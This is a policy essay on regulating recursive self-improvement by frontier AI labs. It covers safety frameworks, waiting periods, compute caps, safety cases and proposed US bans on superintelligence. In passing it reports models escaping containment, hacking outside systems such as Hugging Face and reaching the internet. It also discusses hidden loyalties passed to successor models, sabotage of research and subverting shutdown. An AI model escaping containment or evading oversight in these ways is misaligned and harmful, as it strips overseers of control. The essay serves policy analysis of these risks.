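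In November OpenAI described the system it had built after these incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research it relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break out of containment.

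OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI attributes the remaining delay to stored permissions and is trying to reduce it to zero. For frontier research, output also stops if Control Room fails. In September, however, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate. A faster switch would have helped only if that time was spent carrying out a decision to stop the job rather than making it. OpenAI has addressed this for one kind of incident by stopping a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

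The move from research to staff use matters more for recursive self-improvement. It takes a model out of containment and gives it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. From then on, OpenAI depends more on alignment, along with monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests, so the alignment tests before this stage have to be good. But those tests check whether the model behaves well, and a well-behaved model could still automate research faster than people could follow.

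Safety cases are supposed to bring this evidence together. OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and has not yet turned the guidelines into a formal framework.

Both pauses count in the labs' favour. No law required them, and they delayed valuable products. OpenAI also allowed two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to publish their own reports on the July incident. But the company stopped only after its models had escaped, and it alone decided when to resume. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The company was responding to break-ins and internet access, which are easy to recognise as failures, rather than to AI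 doing too much of the research. Managers have much less reason to stop automated research when it is going well.

### Commercial pressure

A lab that slows down gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, so investors now judge its decisions every trading day. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports from Reuters. Those risks fall mostly on people who own no shares, which weakens the claim that labs bear the consequences of their decisions. A lab loses money when a product is delayed or someone sues, but it would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a global disaster. Sam Altman seems to take the pressure from investors seriously, since he said OpenAI would put off its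 own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Anthropic's defenders can point to its legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh its public mission against its shareholders' profits, and the trust was designed to keep the board from answering to investors alone. But the law does little to make directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between mission and profit.

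Anthropic's behaviour so far gives its defenders a better argument. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Few companies risk their share price like that so soon after listing. But a pause in general release does not stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model to build the next one, apart from the 14 days it has promised to wait.

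### Frameworks that labs can rewrite

The companies can also change their frameworks whenever they want. The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, implied that the company would have to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

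The largest change came in February 2026. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) confirmed that if a model crossed its threshold for automated AI research, the company would have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks of misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the industry should do, and made most of the demanding safeguards recommendations for the industry.

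Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. That may be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the promise was easy to keep. OpenAI's framework has also changed. The December 2023 original, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited both development and deployment according to the level of risk. The 2025 version kept both limits, but let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

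Labs reply that they must be free to change their rules as they learn, and that not every change has weakened them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer. It also promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version hid something important. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their revisions, so critics can at least see what has changed. But Anthropic's board only has to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy. Anyone relying on a promise to stop at some future threshold has to trust that the people who made it will still want to keep it when they reach that threshold.

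Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to ask for shared rules. Anthropic writes that outside bodies would probably be best placed to decide which safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI now wants common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. This weakens the case for leaving the decision to each lab, since two of the companies that would hold the power say they cannot use it properly alone.

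### What a lab could do with the power

Even a lab that kept its models under control might gain too much power. Forethought examines this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize control of a country today needs help from soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove much of this check.

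They describe three ways it could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions come to rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Automated research done in secret makes the last two much easier. A lab could use its best model to develop successors, release none of them, and pull far ahead before governments or rivals noticed. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to each successor. The research would also involve fewer people who might discover the plan and report it.

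No lab has done this, and a coup would need much more than a good model. Defenders of the labs can also answer that a government in charge of the same systems might be more dangerous, because it already has an army and a police force. Davidson and his co-authors include heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup. Their remedies include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful ones among several institutions, so that no single group controls them. A lab could adopt both voluntarily, but its leaders would give up some of their power.

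Anthropic's plan to log everything important in its AI development would help, since it covers suspicious behaviour by people as well as by models. Its policy also describes stricter controls that would prevent even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules for using its own AI. But Anthropic includes these controls in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

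## The case for a speed limit set by government

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A few more such delays could put Anthropic behind its rivals but would hardly slow the frontier, because those rivals would carry on. If the law made every lab slow down equally, no lab would fall behind and everyone would have more time for security and alignment work.

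The labs cannot easily get the same result by agreement. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and an agreement does not bind companies that don't join. Some people also think companies should not make this choice at all. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI as saying that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress. Wolfe added that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers know what the labs are training and how they use it internally.

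### What the labs' employees asked for

Wolfe was explaining why he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July. Amodei and Kaplan signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

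The letter's signatories asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a pause or an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. Because the request was conditional, people could sign even if they disagreed about whether that time had come. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

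The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of a speed limit, but much weaker evidence that they would use it now. By a count on the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that the best-known researchers signed at a higher rate, and that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. One large lab that refuses to slow down may keep the others racing, which is a reason to want a law instead of a pledge. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild, given that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 90 per cent or more.

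Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a more practical complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). The trouble with pacing, Leicht wrote, is that "no one knows what that means", and if nobody works out the details, policymakers will rush to adopt a flawed version.

### Amodei's two essays

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which suggested to him that more capable agents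 with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei saw little sense in earlier calls to slow down. He wrote that nobody in 2023 could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment.

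His September plan began with outside evaluators inside each lab. The democracies would then set common limits for their companies and finally seek agreement with other governments. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that his proposed agreement with China included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The November sequel turned the domestic part of this plan into five principles for legislation:

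1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access.
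4. **A speed limit.** A lab must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain levels of capability, the government blocks further training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Unlike most existing rules, they would also cover internal use. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

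*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions: states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and a company that complies with the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both are hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since large companies usually prefer a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both conditions but complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

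### A waiting period

If the law set a wait of 75 days and the lab in the earlier example finished training Model 7 on 1 March, the lab could test, secure and sell the model during the wait, but its researchers would have to keep using Model 6 until 15 May. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work.

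The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that labs do their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. With a wait that long, the public would probably get a new model before the lab's own researchers did, so outsiders would have months to find its faults before the lab used it for research. The wait would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

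Auditors would need to know when the lab finished training the model and what the lab has used it for since. The uses are harder to check than the date, because auditors have to look at what the model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this with some practice. They also want exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but only if labs can't exploit them, for instance by describing an experiment on training methods as safety work.

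To stop a lab from avoiding the waiting period through many small updates, the law could restart the period whenever the lab changes the model's weights. But harmless corrections would also restart it, so a lab might put off fixing a fault in a model its researchers were already using.

### A cap on research compute

A research compute cap limits how much of its computing power a lab may spend on making AI more capable. It directly restricts something every lab needs, and nobody has to judge how dangerous a particular model is. The difficulty is finding out what all the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a procedure with three steps:

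1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long.
2. It sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, using both AI and people, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. It publishes the share of computing that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

In one example, a lab spends 64 per cent of its computing on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under a cap, capabilities research gets 19 per cent and customers get 51 per cent, with more also going to safety research and to software that monitors for misuse. The lab uses its chips as much as before and has far more computing to sell. This should make a cap easier for companies to accept than a pause, although a lab that expects its next model to earn much more than its current one would still be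 worse off.

The definition of capabilities research is deliberately broad, because a narrower one would let a lab relabel its research. It covers training, experiments, data preparation, the AI agents that help with any of these, and safety work that also makes models more capable. A lab could still hide some chips from the auditor or misreport what the chips were doing. It could also train on the answers its models give to customers, so Larsen and Dean separately list the computing used to produce those answers.

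Lifland and colleagues propose requiring labs to spend, say, 70 per cent of their computing on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A lab that disguised capabilities research as safety research would pay for it alone but share the benefits with all its competitors. However, some safety experiments need the lab's real production code, which no lab wants to publish, so a strict publication rule could make the safety research less useful.

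A percentage cap also weakens as a lab buys more chips. If its stock doubles, 15 per cent of the new total is as much computing as 30 per cent of the old one. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests setting the limit at a fixed amount, such as a tenth of the computing the lab was using at the end of 2026.

The think tank IFP would make the restriction conditional. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources from that research to serving customers or making automated research safer. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but brings back the problem of defining a usable threshold.

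### Approval that depends on a safety case

The third mechanism, as Westover describes it, lets a company deploy a model only if it can persuade outside auditors that people will stay in control of the model and that it will do no damage. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities is similar.

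The auditors measure risk, which is far harder to quantify than days or chips. Lifland and colleagues sketch a method in which several independent assessors, each with an employee's access to a lab, would estimate the chance that the lab's work over a coming period leads to disaster. The government would combine their estimates and compare the result with a legal limit.

Their example limits each company to about a 1 per cent risk of disaster per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. They acknowledge that this risk is enormously high, and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose the limit because the same example assumes a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover at full speed. These figures are illustrative,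 but they show how much risk a regulator might have to tolerate if it could slow the labs only a little.

This approach has an advantage over the other two because it rewards a lab for being safe, not just for being slow. A lab could move quickly while the evidence was good. Unlike a compute cap, this approach would also give the lab a reason to choose a less efficient design that people could understand better, or to withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor.

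Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without firm principles, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. A lab could stay within the rules by persuading the assessors, and Westover expects that labs would go on taking the same risks "with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour some companies over others, whereas a compute cap would treat all frontier companies alike, and an official who let one exceed it would be easier to catch.

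He also thinks this kind of approval would come too late. He compares relying on it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Someone could also steal a lab's methods before the lab had a dangerous model to seek approval for.

Amodei answers the charge of arbitrariness by proposing a well-defined administrative process, so that officials cannot decide on a whim or in secret. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. But he still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own benefit. That seems right. Safety cases are too weak to be the only check, so it makes sense to rely for now on limits on things an auditor can count. But that weakness is a poor reason to leave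 the same uncertain judgement to the company that wants to proceed.

### How much time the limits would buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate these delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

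A two-week waiting period for every new model slows progress much more than a six-week delay to a single pretraining run. Under the waiting period, researchers always work with older tools and use them to build the next ones, so the lost time accumulates. When only one pretraining run is delayed, research continues in the meantime. The run can then use six more weeks of improvements, which probably recovers most of the lost time.

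A wait also has more effect when progress is fast. For example, if better models doubled the speed of a lab's research every two years, a 75-day-old model would give the lab about 93 per cent of the speed its newest model would. If the speed doubled every three months, the older model would give it only about 56 per cent. Lifland and colleagues argue that a wait should appeal to sceptics as well, because labs would lose little by waiting if AI does little to speed up research.

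The figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small updates, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are also medians of very wide ranges. The group that built the model behind these estimates wants AI to slow down, although the estimates make a popular proposal look weaker.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on research compute, also starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is plausible compared with the other figures, since a lab that now spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research would have to cut that share by more than three-quarters. But a fixed percentage cap causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger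 is greater and better AI could help with safety research. A waiting period adds relatively more delay at that stage, which is a good argument for combining it with a cap.

On its own, the proposed wait is too short to matter by Amodei's own standard. He hopes for an extra year or two, and the wait would provide about two months before AI research was fully automated. Lifland recommends a longer wait, and Westover suggests six months as a stopgap. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. A short wait is easier to defend as a start. It would give evaluators a fixed time to examine each model before labs used it for AI research, and give officials and labs practice with a rule that an agency could later tighten.

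### The bills in Congress and California

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, as Amodei wants. They differ in how much discretion they give the regulator and how much of a lab's internal work they cover.

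Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a regulator that wanted to block a model would probably have to rely more on its own judgement, which makes the objection about arbitrary decisions more serious.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be a strong check on what reaches the public, but recursive self-improvement does not require a release. A lab could use an unreleased model for months to help build its successor before applying for approval. The bill would prevent this only if its power to block dangerous models also covered unreleased ones.

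The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a speed limit. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal use, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Democrats take control of both houses that January, as Parekh notes in a second post on the subject. That may help such bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

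California may act sooner. On 8 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap research compute and impose a waiting period from 1 April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the waiting period. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and they have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

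They nevertheless found several ways around it. The largest is an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that size may be better than the older, larger models that have finished the waiting period. A lab could therefore do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. A lab might also let a start-up do the research with the lab's latest model and then obtain the results. And because each developer could choose how to measure its own computing, it could pick the method that gave the lowest figure for research.

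The bill would fine developers up to $1 million or a share of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day, but it does not yet specify the share. Independent checks of the labs' compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself.

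## The case for prohibiting it

Some critics think even a strict speed limit allows too much. They argue that a few more months would make little difference if people are about to lose control of AI for good. They want the law to forbid recursive self-improvement, or the superintelligence it might lead to (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work), until there is good reason to think it safe.

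Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, responded to Amodei's first essay by comparing the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström decided he had been too generous and changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

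Häggström was reacting to Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that each wait would delay progress by the full 14 days. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is indeed lower, at about four weeks, though it measures the delay to a different milestone. Häggström also assumes that waiting creates no "technological overhang", such as a stock of unused chips that would let a lab catch up quickly afterwards.

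Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would gain more time, but he wants it to bind every lab. Häggström does not accept that condition. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. People debated this position in the autumn of 2026 under the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander wrote against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it. Häggström's principle is persuasive if stopping one lab would prevent the disaster, but less so if a rival would cause the same disaster a few months later. That is why most people who want a prohibition want it in law.

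### Control, irreversibility and consent

A lab can test a model and watch what it does, but it has much less evidence to rely on when that model builds a successor and the successor builds another. The lab must then rely on each generation to preserve what people intended, and nobody has a proven way of ensuring that. Even small chances of failure add up. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of producing a successor as well aligned as itself, the chance that every step had gone well would be about 74 per cent after six generations and about 54 per cent after twelve. The 95 per cent is only an example. A good model might also find and repair faults it inherited, but a model with faulty aims may not treat them as faults.

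Some people who favour a ban think disaster is likely without one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But people can support a ban without being so pessimistic. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

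Wrongly allowing recursive self-improvement could also do far more harm than wrongly banning it. If a country bans it and it would have been safe, people lose some years of faster progress in medicine and science, but lawmakers can lift the ban when they realise their mistake. If the country allows it and loses control, there may be nobody left who can change course. A ban would also do irreversible harm, because some people would die of diseases that automated research might have cured. How long a ban should last therefore depends on the chance of disaster. Few people would accept a delay of decades to avoid a one-in-a-million chance, but many would to avoid a one-in-ten chance. Nobody can estimate the chance with much confidence, which supports a temporary ban more than a permanent one.

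The argument from consent is that almost nobody has agreed to a risk that everyone would bear. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

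This shows that elected lawmakers should make the decision, but not that they should decide against RSI. If Congress licensed it after a long public debate, the public would have had its say. Labs may currently proceed until someone stops them. The need for consent supports reversing that default, so that they may not proceed until the public has agreed.

### The superintelligence statement

The best-known call for such a default is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Soon afterwards, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures on both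 the left and the right.

Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. But the statement does not specify how to measure either condition or who would do so. Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is close, so a broad consensus on its safety could take decades, and a minority could always deny that one existed. Public buy-in could mean a vote in Congress, a referendum or a series of favorable polls.

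Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and others objected that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium and that carrying one out would be very hard. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. A year later, several politicians had tried to, though the results so far suggest that Ball was right about the difficulty.

The statement also targets a result, superintelligence, whereas recursive self-improvement is a process that might lead to it. A law that banned only superintelligence would leave labs free to automate their research up to the last step, and they might not know which step was the last. Anyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously therefore has a reason to support banning the process too.

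A poll published with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. This is real support, but the figure combines people who never want superintelligence with people who would accept it after proof of safety, and few people would want a company to build something that nobody had shown to be safe. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned a delay to new medicines or the risk that China would get there first. The poll also doesn't show what people think of automated AI research, which most of them have probably never had a reason to consider. Lawmakers can reasonably take the result as evidence that the public wants proof of safety before anyone proceeds, but not as evidence of support for any particular bill.

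### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban AI with certain traits that could lead to it, and pause work on the largest models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets rules.

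The sponsors appear to have changed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That bar was already low. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals human reasoning.

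The bill they introduced sets a higher bar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Only Congress could lift the ban, by passing another law. The sponsors share the aim of the October 2025 statement, but the statement would end its prohibition once its two conditions were met, and the bill contains no such conditions.

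They lost at least one likely ally because the ban would be permanent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

The ban on traits matters most for recursive self-improvement. Del Schlangen examined it for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first being "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include breaking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying its own functions. Under the bill, nobody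 may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The ban covers deployment inside a company, so a lab could not avoid it by keeping a model for its own researchers.

The pause is simpler. It would start at once, apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. An administration that disliked the pause could end it only by staffing the department and writing its rules, but it could appoint sympathetic officials and make the rules weak. As with SB 27's exemption, which uses the same threshold, a small new model that was very good at AI research could also escape the pause. The ban on traits would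 cover that model because it applies to models of any size.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company. In *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Grabien's transcript of his remarks, Casar presents his bill as modelled directly on nuclear law, with export controls on hardware and knowledge, and diplomacy with allies and adversaries.

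The comparison with nuclear weapons explains why the sponsors want to punish possession and development before anyone has done harm. It is less helpful in deciding what to ban. A nuclear weapon has no everyday use, and inspectors can distinguish its materials from ordinary reactor fuel, but a model that can improve AI may also be the one a bank uses to maintain its software.

### Whether it would outlaw AI already in use

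Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. He relies partly on the sponsors' press release, which said current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so if the press release was accurate, the labs would break the law as soon as the bill took effect.

He is largely right about the wording. The bill covers models that greatly accelerate AI research as well as those that automate it. The labs could argue that "automate" means automating all of the research, which no model has yet done, and American courts often interpret an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. But Anthropic would struggle to persuade a court that its models didn't speed up research much, having told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. That disclosure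 was based partly on models it had yet to build, so its current ones might be a closer case. The trait of deceiving people is worse for the labs, because any model that can write a convincing lie in a story arguably has that capacity.

The ban on possession would apply to people outside the labs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and on a literal reading the bill would make keeping it a crime if the model had one of the traits. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a person could go to prison for ignoring an obvious risk that a model had a banned trait. A company can live with an unclear rule that leads to a review or a fine, but vagueness is much more serious when the penalty is prison, because engineers need to be able to tell in advance what is illegal.

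Schlangen also notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The missing definition matters less than it seems, because the first trait includes most of what the term describes. The larger problem is that this trait is a capability, so a model that could speed up AI research would be illegal even if its owner used it only to design drugs.

The sponsors have answered part of this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But his reply addresses only the pause, which exempts smaller models, while the ban on traits has no such exemption. In another transcript, Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he describes the target as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Few would object to banning that, but the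 bill he introduced covers far more.

A more useful reply in their summary is that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. A company might therefore be able to keep a model on sale after removing whatever made it illegal. That could work for some capabilities, but research ability would be much harder to remove, because much AI research is programming, and a model that could no longer program would lose many of its customers.

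The sponsors may not see all this as a flaw. They cited what current models can do as a reason to act, so they probably think some models on sale today should be illegal in their present form. That position is defensible, but it is much more radical than banning a future machine that nobody can turn off, and voters who favour banning superintelligence do not necessarily support it.

### Narrower bans

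In late September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, gave CNBC a summary of a bill he planned to introduce. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that, on its own, changes its main goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. The ban would end only once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had given its approval.

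The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, audit them, and set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees could face criminal charges for disabling safeguards, logging or containment, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. These acts are specific enough that a programmer would usually know whether they had committed one. The threat of prosecution would also give staff a strong reason to refuse a manager's order to switch off logging.

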